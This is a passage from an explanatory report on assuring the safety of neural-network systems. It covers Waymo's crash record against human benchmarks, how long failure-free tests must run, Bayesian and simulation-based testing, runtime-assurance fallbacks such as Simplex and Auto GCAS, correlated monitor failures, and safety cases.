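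In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, published an independent check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) merged duplicates in the federal reports for July 2021 to December 2024, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They removed those that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved a driverless Waymo. Waymo's driverless cars had covered about 50 million miles.

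| Type of crash | Analysis | Waymo cars, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Serious enough to report to the police | Teoh and colleagues | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
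| Injury, among crashes serious enough to report | Teoh and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

Austin was the exception in the IIHS study. Waymo's crash rate there was 3.6 per million miles, slightly above the human rate of 3.48, but that rate came from only two crashes in little more than half a million miles. Two crashes are compatible with a true rate from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, so the exception was probably due to chance.

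### Objections to the benchmark

The two analyses agree closely on the reduction in injury crashes but not on how often human drivers have them. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Correcting the lower figure for unreported crashes would raise it only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap presumably arises because Waymo weights its benchmark towards the busiest districts, while Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area. Waymo's own rate in the city, 0.67, is still 47% below the lower benchmark before that correction, even though the comparison is unfair to Waymo, which reports even minor injuries.

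Another objection is that the average human driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows how they affect safety on today's roads, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate, and add that crashing less than people do does not make a car "safe". The average also includes old cars, so an insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo compared Waymo's cars with recent models driven by people. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims.

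Robotaxis also travel empty between passengers, so fewer people can be hurt in their crashes. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, and 81% of the empty cars' crashes caused only property damage, compared with 55% for occupied cars. Empty cars therefore explain some of the reduction in injuries, but they cannot explain the 82% reduction in crashes that set off an airbag, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

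Neither analysis adjusts for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The counts also leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, to match police records, which omit untouched vehicles. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes one such crash. In October 2025 a Waymo took a wrong route onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in a lane just past the entrance ramp. A car swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

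A review covered 78 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Most of Waymo's apparent mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long. A fleet can therefore have a low crash rate and still create a hazard that the rate only partly measures.

Until the IIHS study, critics could also object that Waymo's own researchers had done most of the analysis. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) made the sceptical case in January. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* disagreed, but accepted that outside evaluators should repeat some of the work. The IIHS researchers have now done so with a different method, though they too had to rely on Waymo for its mileage. Because the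 gap is large and the methods agree, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are in fewer injury crashes on city streets than human-driven cars, but this evidence does not extend to other companies' robotaxis.

### How long a test without failures must be

For rarer failures, engineers need to know how much a clean record proves. Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is

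$$P(\text{no failure}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, the test must be long enough that a system failing at rate λ would pass only 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives

$$t = \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

Showing that a system meets a limit of one failure in 1,000 hours therefore requires about 3,000 hours without a failure. The same rule applies to failures per use, so showing that an injector meets the FDA's limit of one failed injection in 100,000 requires about 300,000 successful injections, which a manufacturer can perform on a bench.

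The formula also assumes that the test follows the operational profile and that somebody notices every failure. The evening taxis in the earlier example missed ten times as many pedestrians as the delivery vans, so a failure-free record for the vans would not justify using the taxis.

Aircraft systems would need impossibly long tests. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail once in a billion ten-hour missions, or once in 10 billion hours on average. Running one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the system meets this limit would take three times as many hours, all without a failure. The FAA's limit for catastrophic failures is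 less strict, at one in a billion hours, but showing that a system meets it with the same confidence would still take 3 billion failure-free hours.

Butler and Finelli also examined whether developers could save time by fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug and on 0.08% after they had removed six. If the trend continued, they would reach the target after removing 23 bugs. At ten inputs a second, finding the last of these would take 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, this time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. The argument concerns conventional software, but the calculation doesn't depend on how the program works, so it applies equally to a neural network.

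Testers can work much faster than real time when a system receives few inputs. An aircraft's flight controls process at least ten inputs a second, so testers cannot easily do this. If a system receives one input a day and testers can check each in a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure falls from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. Software that reads retinal photographs is closer to this case, because a computer can process years of stored images in a few days. Someone still has to establish the right diagnosis for each photograph, and Butler and Finelli warn that checking answers often takes longer than producing them.

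### What the record can show about deaths

Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied the same rule to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death just to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Showing that the cars meet the European Union's indicative criterion of about one death per 300 million miles would take about 900 million miles without a death.

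Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost enough for RAND's test, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the federal reports up to December 2024. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 Incident Tracker* dates the first fatal collision involving a fully driverless car to January 2025. In September 2025, according to Understanding AI, a motorcycle hit the rear of a Waymo that was pulling into a car park. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider died in hospital. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car struck him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026).

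That makes at least three fatal crashes, two of them within the 271.3 million miles. The other, in Dallas, happened after June 2026 and outside the five areas. Waymo does not publish deaths as a separate category, so the true number could be higher.

Each death during the test increases the mileage needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the death rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles. The table gives this mileage, assuming each fatal crash kills one person.

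| Fatal crashes during the test | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Given its two fatal crashes, Waymo has driven less than half the distance it needs to show a fatal crash rate below the human benchmark. The calculation counts crashes regardless of fault. Excluding crashes that other people caused might bring the count to zero, but such crashes would then have to be excluded from the human benchmark too.

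RAND's benchmark is also a poor match, because it includes freeways and country roads. In the more comparable IIHS data, human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles off the freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles, counting every vehicle in each crash. At that rate, Waymo's cars would be involved in about six fatal crashes over the miles they have driven, and the chance of two or fewer would be about 6%. This suggests that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers, but the evidence falls just short of the usual 5% standard, and one more fatal crash would weaken it considerably.

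The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is evidence of fewer deaths only if the share of serious crashes that are fatal is about the same for robotaxis as for human drivers. By the benchmarks above, that share is roughly one in ten for human drivers. Waymo's share is much higher if both fatal crashes are among its three or so serious ones, but three crashes are far too few to establish a difference.

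Jonathan Slotkin compared Waymo's results at about 100 million miles to a clinical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment is working. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) discusses his article and argues for waiting until the cars have driven billions of miles. Slotkin's comparison is reasonable for injuries, where the fleet has had hundreds fewer crashes than its benchmark. For deaths, CleanTechnica is right that more miles are needed, and Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

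Small numbers of crashes can also make self-driving cars look worse than human drivers. A report from Hunter College and Open Plans, which Changing Lanes discusses, put Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times that of New York's ride-hail drivers. Waymo's rate was based on three crashes. Allowing only for chance, a count of three is compatible with a true average between about 0.6 and 8.8, so the ratio could be anywhere from 0.3 to 4.4. Professional drivers may well be a harder benchmark than the general public, but three crashes are too few to show whether Waymo meets it.

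### Adding what engineers knew before the test

RAND's calculation leaves out everything engineers knew before road testing began. Bayesian methods include it, but the answer can depend heavily on the exact shape of the prior, which nobody can justify in detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers make only a few statements about the failure rate, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits them. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues set out the approach in 2011, and Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied it to road tests of autonomous vehicles in 2019.

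Suppose the tolerable failure rate is λ, and the engineers designed the system to be ten times better. From proofs, simulation and the quality of the development work, they judge with probability θ that they achieved this. The least favourable prior puts the probability θ at a rate of exactly λ/10, the worst value that still meets the design goal. It puts the rest just above λ, where the system is unacceptable but most likely to pass the test. After t hours without a failure, the odds that the rate is tolerable are at least

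$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\; e^{0.9\lambda t}$$

The first factor is the odds before the test, and the second is how much more likely a system with a failure rate of λ/10 is to pass than one with a rate of λ. Engineers who are 90% confident before the test have odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95% requires odds of 19 to 1, so the test must multiply their odds by 2.1, which takes 0.83/λ hours instead of 3/λ. The table applies the method to RAND's death rate.

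| Prior probability that the car is ten times better than the limit | Miles without a death needed for 95% probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Prior evidence therefore shortens the test only if it is strong. At 50% prior confidence, the test is slightly longer than RAND's, because the method allows for a prior in which every system that misses the goal has a failure rate just above the tolerable limit and is hard to expose. RAND's 95% is the chance that a system at the limit would fail the test, whereas the Bayesian 95% is the probability, given the prior, that the tested system is within the limit.

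The obvious weakness is θ, because a team that has just spent five years on a car may be too sure of it. If θ should be 50% rather than 90%, 76 million miles raise the probability only to about 68%. A failure during the test is also a problem, because the least favourable prior then assigns the probability θ to a failure rate of zero, which the failure rules out. The claim then cannot be supported unless engineers can also state a lower limit on the rate.

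At the failure-rate limits used in aviation, almost all the confidence that a system meets the limit has to come from the prior. If the limit is one failure in a billion hours, a million hours without a failure multiplies the odds that the system meets it by only 1.0009. Such a test would give engineers no reason to be confident in the system unless they already were.

### Why a software update weakens the record

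All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. Retraining can change every weight in a network, and an update that improves detection at dusk may introduce an error by day, so strictly the new version has no testing or service record.

Waymo combines the miles of all its software versions. It points out that researchers routinely group several manufacturers' systems when they study a technology such as automatic braking, and that splitting the record would leave too few crashes in each part. Combining the miles is reasonable for estimating the programme's overall record, but it can hide a bad release. If the newest version had driven the last 5 million of the 271.3 million miles with ten times the usual rate of injury crashes, the combined rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.78 per million miles, still 79% below the human benchmark. The cars now on the road would have a rate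 of 6.7, well above the benchmark.

The time a new software version needs to build its own safety record depends on the kind of crash. In the first half of 2026, Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month. At the human benchmark rate, that distance would produce about 64 injury crashes, between three and four serious-injury crashes, and less than half of one fatal crash. A month would therefore be enough to detect a large change in injury crashes, and a month with no serious-injury crashes would be just enough to support a claim that the software is better than human drivers at avoiding them. If the company updates its software even once a year, each version may be replaced before it has its own evidence about deaths.

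Developers therefore need a reason to apply evidence from the old version to the new one. They can run the new version on recordings of past incidents and check that it handles them at least as well, but this tests only situations the fleet has already encountered. They can also treat the old version's record as prior evidence, but must then judge how likely the update was to make the system worse. Waymo reviews each candidate release before it goes into service, then uses the road record to check whether those reviews were sound.

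Such checks need prompt data. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the federal reporting system is inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion. Companies do not have to report their mileage, and Teoh and colleagues consider their method of reading every crash description unsustainable as fleets grow.

### Making rare failures common in simulation

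Simulation lets engineers test a new version before release, but simulating ordinary driving is slow, as road testing is, because it takes so many miles to show a low failure rate. The earlier certification work on aircraft collision avoidance used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if every one had ended safely, they could have shown only that the failure rate was below about one in 500,000 encounters.

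Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more frequent and then corrects for having done so. If f(x) is the probability of situation x on real roads and g(x) is its probability in the simulator, the estimated crash rate over N runs is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}$$

where c is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. Suppose one pedestrian encounter in 10,000 involves a dark coat at dusk, and the car hits the person in a tenth of these encounters but never in any other. The true rate is one crash in 100,000 encounters. Engineers could make half of 1,000 simulated encounters dark coats at dusk, which should produce about 50 crashes. Each has a weight of 0.0001 divided by 0.5, or 0.0002. The weights add up to 0.01, and dividing by 1,000 runs gives the correct rate. Ordinary simulation would need 5 million runs to produce 50 crashes.

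The method requires engineers to have some idea of which conditions cause crashes. If the crashes all involve pedestrians in dark coats at dusk, and engineers never simulate such pedestrians, the formula returns a crash rate of zero, and more runs will not reveal the mistake.

Adaptive stress testing uses a learning algorithm to search a simulation for the most likely ways a system can fail. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. The algorithm controls disturbances in the simulation, such as the other pilot's manoeuvres. It is rewarded for causing a collision and penalised for using improbable disturbances. The search gives developers faults to fix but no failure rate, because it does not measure the total probability of all failures.

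Learned adversarial traffic combines the search for failures with the correction. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated drivers to cut in or brake when this was most likely to expose a weakness, and to drive normally otherwise. Crashes are so rare in ordinary traffic that a learning algorithm gets almost no useful signal from it, so they removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They recorded how much more often each manoeuvre occurred than in real traffic so that they could weight the crashes as above.

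Researchers tested a real automated car on highway and urban test tracks, feeding it simulated traffic as if the other vehicles were there. The method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic would have. That speed-up would reduce RAND's 275 million miles to somewhere between 2,750 and 275,000. The gain varies greatly with the system and the method. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues reported in 2018 that their form of importance sampling was 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary simulation.

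### Whether the simulator is right

A faster method reduces the random error in an estimate but does not correct errors in the simulator. In the dusk example, if dark coats are ten times as common as the engineers assumed, the true crash rate is ten times their estimate. If simulated coats stand out better than real ones, the car may hit one pedestrian in 100 in simulation but one in ten on the road, and the estimate is again ten times too low. Both errors together would make the estimate 100 times too low, even though its confidence interval would be narrow.

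Feng and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using a real car on a real road surface. But the other vehicles were simulated, so the test did not measure whether the car's cameras would have detected them. Errors in the model of human driving also matter more in an accelerated test, because such a test concentrates on rare behaviour, for which there is the least data.

Developers can reconstruct real crashes instead of inventing situations. Waymo simulated its software in place of human drivers in fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. These results support the expectation that the software would reduce deaths, but reconstructing crashes that human drivers had cannot reveal the kinds of crash that only the software would cause, such as by stopping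 on a freeway.

Engineers can best check a simulator by using it to predict the rate of a common event and then measuring that rate on the road. If the simulator predicts 40 hard-braking events per 1,000 miles and the fleet records 42, its model of everyday traffic is probably good. The same comparison for fatal crashes would need the hundreds of millions of miles of driving that simulation was meant to replace. Engineers who use a simulator to estimate the death rate must therefore assume that its accuracy for frequent events carries over to the rarest ones.

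## Automatic monitors and fallbacks around the network

A network's service record is weaker evidence of safety after retraining, and proofs about perception lack a specification to check against. Some engineers therefore leave the network uncertified and certify a simpler mechanism that overrules it when it is about to cause harm, an approach they call runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the safety proof does not depend on how the main controller works, so it gets no harder as the network grows and engineers need not repeat it after an update. The paper adds that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

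### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which control engineers developed in the 1990s. It has four parts:

1. An advanced controller, such as a neural network, proposes a command.
2. A safety controller has one simple job, such as braking as hard as possible.
3. The recoverable region is the set of states from which the safety controller can still prevent harm.
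4. Decision logic predicts where the proposed command would lead. If the result is inside the recoverable region, the command goes through. Otherwise, the safety controller takes over.

A car can be outside the recoverable region before it has hit anything. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. For a car travelling at speed v towards a fixed obstacle at distance d, with maximum braking a, the recoverable region is

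$$v^2 \le 2ad$$

A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. Suppose an obstacle is 42 metres away and the decision logic runs ten times a second. If the network proposes a steady speed, the car will be 40 metres from the obstacle at the next check and can still just stop, so the decision logic accepts the command. If the network proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, the car would need 40.8 metres to stop at the next check and have only about 40, so the decision logic rejects the command and brakes.

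The car starts inside the recoverable region, and both an accepted command and full braking keep it there. Repeating this check therefore keeps the car inside the region, whatever the network proposes. This safety proof assumes that the distance is correct and that the brakes work as modelled. On a wet road with half the grip, the car would need 80 metres to stop. Engineers can assume the weaker braking, but the car will then brake unnecessarily early on dry roads.

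Working out the whole region in advance may take too much computation for complicated vehicles. The decision logic can instead simulate the safety controller's manoeuvre from the predicted state and check that it ends safely. A car could stop in a safe place, for example, while an aeroplane could circle clear of obstacles. Hobbs and colleagues warn that longer simulations are more sensitive to errors in the measurements and the model.

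### The aviation standard

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the standards organisation ASTM, gives developers guidance on runtime assurance, mainly for unmanned aircraft. Its examples include a machine-learning autopilot and a neural network for flight control. Developers can use runtime assurance for components that lack the usual aviation development records, such as car parts with a long service history.

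In *ASTM F3269*, working group members Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain that the draft edition requires the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to meet the level of assurance required for the network's task. If a failure in that task could destroy the aircraft, all three need the highest level. An input manager also checks incoming data for consistency, so that unreliable data do not corrupt the monitor.

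The network may operate only where a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. If developers want an aircraft to fly at up to 100 knots but its recovery function works only up to 80, they must improve the recovery function or limit the aircraft to 80 knots.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used runtime assurance on F-16 fighters since 2014, with the human pilot as the advanced controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

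In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than 10 seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved, and EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* reports 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The totals probably differ because they cover different periods and aircraft. The Air Force laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. If both figures are right,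 the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 deaths.

These saves are strong evidence that an automatic fallback can work in service, but they are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because the counts leave out flying hours and crashes the system failed to prevent. Auto GCAS also has an easier detection problem than a car does, because the ground is fixed and mapped, while pedestrians are not.

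The designers put doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable continuing. From the results, the designers decided that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds left to avoid the ground, because an alert pilot would already have acted by then.

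### What can trigger the fallback

The simplest triggers are physical limits, such as a maximum speed or the edge of a permitted flying area. Engineers can also check a network's outputs against explicit rules. Shafaei, Kugele and Osman (2018) propose this for driving networks in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, with rules such as which side cars may overtake on.

A control barrier function allows a more gradual response than switching to full braking. It is a function h that is positive inside the recoverable region and zero at its edge. The controller must satisfy

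$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

The constant γ sets how quickly the system may approach the edge. At the edge, h is zero and may not fall any further, so the system cannot cross it. For the car, h is 2ad − v², and the condition limits its acceleration u to

$$u \le -a + \frac{\gamma h}{2v}$$

At each moment, the filter applies the permitted acceleration closest to the one the network proposed. The table shows this for a car travelling at 20 metres per second, with maximum braking of 5 metres per second squared and γ = 1 per second. The network proposes an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. Negative values mean braking.

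| Distance to obstacle | Highest permitted acceleration | Barrier function applies | Simplex applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 metres | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 60 metres | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 50 metres | −2.5 | −2.5 | 2 |
| 40 metres | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Both methods need the distance to the obstacle. If that distance comes from the same network that misses the pedestrian at dusk, the road will appear empty and neither method will trigger the brakes. A separate sensor can reveal the mistake when its readings differ from the network's output.

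*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and a conventional algorithm that groups the lidar points into obstacles. Under stated conditions, the algorithm is proven to detect any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With illustrative values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.3 metres, detection of a child one metre tall would be guaranteed only within 35 metres. To stop in that distance, the car could travel at no more than about 67 km/h, before allowing for any reaction time.

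In an earlier version of this design, the car made a full stop whenever the lidar detected a dangerous obstacle that the network had missed. In the version by Bansal and colleagues, the car instead sends the violated safety limit back to the network's part of the system and requests a new plan. It uses the safety controller only if the new plan also fails the check. This avoids some unnecessary stops without weakening the guarantee, which covers whether an obstacle exists but not what it is.

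Other triggers use the network's own uncertainty or detect unfamiliar inputs. Shafaei and colleagues suggest learning the distribution of the training data and switching to the fallback when an input lies too far from it. *Open source toolbox to support safety engineering of neural networks*, from the research institute fortiss, presents a monitor that records which patterns of neuron activity occur in training and checks whether a new pattern is among them. Such out-of-distribution detectors and uncertainty thresholds can both miss the dark coat at dusk, so they are more likely than lidar to fail on the same inputs as the network.

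### When the monitor and the network fail together

If a network misses one in 1,000 of all pedestrians and a monitor misses one in 100, multiplying the two rates gives one undetected miss in 100,000. This is correct only if the monitor's misses are independent of the network's. The table shows how far off the calculation can be when both have trouble with dark coats at dusk.

| Group | Pedestrians | Network misses | Monitor misses | Both miss |
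|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark coats at dusk | 10,000 | 900 | 5,000 | 450 |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 100 | 5,000 | Fewer than 1 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | About 450 |

If the network's and the monitor's misses were independent overall, both would miss only 10 of the million pedestrians. They actually both miss 450, even though their misses are independent within each group. The monitor catches 99% of all pedestrians but only 55% of those the network misses.

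Engineers should therefore test the monitor on the network's own errors. If it catches 299 out of 299, they can be 95% confident that it misses at most one in 100, provided the errors are representative. But a network that misses one pedestrian in 1,000 would have to encounter about 300,000 pedestrians to make that many errors. Testing the network and monitor together for a failure rate of one in 100,000 would also take about 300,000 pedestrians.

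This testing is impossible at aviation's failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) consider programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the programs fail independently, two will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test will still probably show no joint failures. Engineers who took that result as proof of independence would underestimate the rate of joint failure by a factor of about 1,000.

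John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption on conventional software in 1986. They ran 27 separately written versions of the same program on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on seven inputs in 10,000. At that rate, two independent programs would both fail on about one input in 2 million. Knight and Leveson found far more shared failures than independent programs would produce and rejected the assumption with 99% confidence.

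Butler and Finelli report that other experiments confirmed the result, although researchers debated its credibility. A likely explanation is that different programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult. Such experiments can disprove independence for fairly unreliable programs, but they cannot establish it for very reliable ones, whose joint failures are too rare to observe.

Two neural networks may share even more than two conventional programs do, including their training images, labels and design. Bansal and colleagues describe correlated faults as common in learned components. Training the networks separately reduces the overlap but does not fill a gap in shared data. A different kind of sensor is a better safeguard, but heavy rain can impair both a camera and a lidar, so engineers still have to measure how often both fail at once.

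### The cost of false alarms

A monitor that checks ten camera frames a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. A false alarm on 1% of them means 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. If the network makes one dangerous error every ten hours, there will be 3,600 false alarms for each dangerous error. Reducing false alarms to one every 100 hours would require a false alarm rate of one in 3.6 million frames.

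One remedy is to act only after three alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, this would reduce them to about one every 28 hours. But a shadow that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause another in the next, so the real improvement would be smaller. Waiting for the third frame also takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost three metres.

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what the fallback does. Hobbs and colleagues point out that people can tolerate a lift door that reopens unnecessarily. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch off Auto GCAS. For a driverless car, an unnecessary stop can itself cause a crash.

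### Proving that the fallback works

Hobbs and colleagues ask, "who checks the checker?" Engineers usually answer by keeping the decision logic and the safety controller simple enough to prove correct. But *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if both run in every control cycle. A fault in the operating system could crash them and leave the network unsupervised.

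Proofs about conventional code have long taken a lot of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that AI is now reducing this work, which could help engineers verify the fallback's code and the software it runs on. However, such proofs do not supply the missing specification for a network that detects pedestrians, and they cannot show that the fallback's assumptions about braking are right.

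### Tasks with no safe simple action

A fallback is useful only if a safe action is available. Shafaei and colleagues assume that engineers know this action beforehand, such as slowing down, stopping or handing control to a driver. But the driver may not be ready, and in fast traffic, stopping can cause a rear-end collision and swerving can cause a collision in the next lane. Even a stationary car can be a hazard, as when a Waymo stopped just past a freeway entrance.

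Designers can provide several fallbacks. A car could pull onto the shoulder if the shoulder is clear, and stop in its lane only as a last resort. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft system that chooses among nine manoeuvres to avoid other aircraft. Having more fallbacks makes it more likely that at least one is safe, but it also makes the decision logic harder to verify.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a design that does not need a simple, verified safety controller. A second complex controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a backup plan, and a verified program checks that the plan is safe. If the next proposal fails the check, the vehicle follows the last plan that passed. In one case study, neural networks occasionally produced unsafe commands, but the architecture still provably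 prevented collisions within groups of F-16s.

A monitor with a fallback works well when a program can reliably check a plan. In traffic, the check depends on predicting what other drivers will do. Allowing for any of them to brake or swerve at any moment could rule out every plan, while assuming normal driving weakens the guarantee. The aviation standard forbids operation wherever no adequate recovery exists, which keeps the system safe but limits what it can do.

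Diagnosis is harder still, because there may be no physical manoeuvre to check. Software that screens for slowly progressing eye disease can refer doubtful cases to a specialist. But when a stroke is suspected, a clot-dissolving drug can kill a patient who is bleeding into the brain, while delay can cause lasting damage in a patient with a clot. Neither giving the drug nor waiting is a safe default, so a simple automatic fallback cannot replace an accurate diagnosis.

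## Safety arguments, standards and regulators

The safety proof for a fallback assumes that the brakes work as modelled. Only tests can confirm this, and those tests cover only the roads and weather that the engineers chose. Supporters of safety cases conclude that no single method justifies relying on a neural network. A safety case combines the evidence in an explicit argument that others can challenge.

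A claim is a statement about the system that could turn out to be false. Evidence is a test result, proof or record that supports a claim. The argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. An assumption is something the argument relies on without proof. A defeater is a reason to doubt the claim, the evidence or the argument.

### A small safety case for the pedestrian detector

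Suppose a car has the detector, a lidar monitor and a braking controller. The car brakes if the detector's prediction set includes "pedestrian" or if the lidar finds an obstacle. The developer claims that, at speeds up to 50 km/h by day and at dusk, the car fails to stop for at most one in a million pedestrians who are in view from 30 metres away. Three smaller claims support this one.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Possible defeater |
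|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction set includes "pedestrian" for 99% of pedestrians | Uncertainty estimate: conformal calibration on 9,999 images of pedestrians | The images come from the same source as those the car will meet | The fleet recorded all the images in summer |
| The lidar misses at most 1 in 10,000 of the pedestrians that the detector misses | Test result: no misses among 30,000 such pedestrians | The testers noticed every miss | The test days were dry, and heavy rain impairs both sensors |
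| The car stops in time whenever either sensor reports a pedestrian | Proof: the controller stops the car for every distance error up to 2 metres | The brakes can slow the car by 5 metres per second squared | A wet road halves the grip |

The detector misses 1 pedestrian in 100, and the lidar misses at most 1 in 10,000 of the pedestrians the detector misses, so at most 1 pedestrian in a million is missed by both. Multiplying the two rates is valid because the engineers tested the lidar on the detector's errors. Collecting 30,000 of those errors would take about 3 million pedestrians, as many as a direct test of the whole car, so the argument saves no testing. A reviewer can still use it to see which assumptions to question.

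Some defeaters are reasons to think a claim is false, such as a recorded collision. Others are reasons to doubt the evidence, such as the discovery of labelling errors in the calibration images. A defeater can also be a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. For example, the summer images may be perfectly labelled but still be weak evidence of performance in November.

The developer can answer a defeater by adding evidence or narrowing the claim. At 50 km/h the car needs about 19 metres to stop on a dry road but 39 metres on a wet one, where it would hit a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. The developer could lower the car's speed on wet roads or exclude them from the operational design domain.

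Doubts about separate claims also add up. If the developer judges each of the three claims 95% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true could be as low as 85%.

### The AMLAS method

Researchers at the University of York created AMLAS, a method for building a safety argument while the network is being developed instead of afterwards. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the method into six stages, each with a template for part of the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) counts 34 pieces of safety evidence produced across the six stages.

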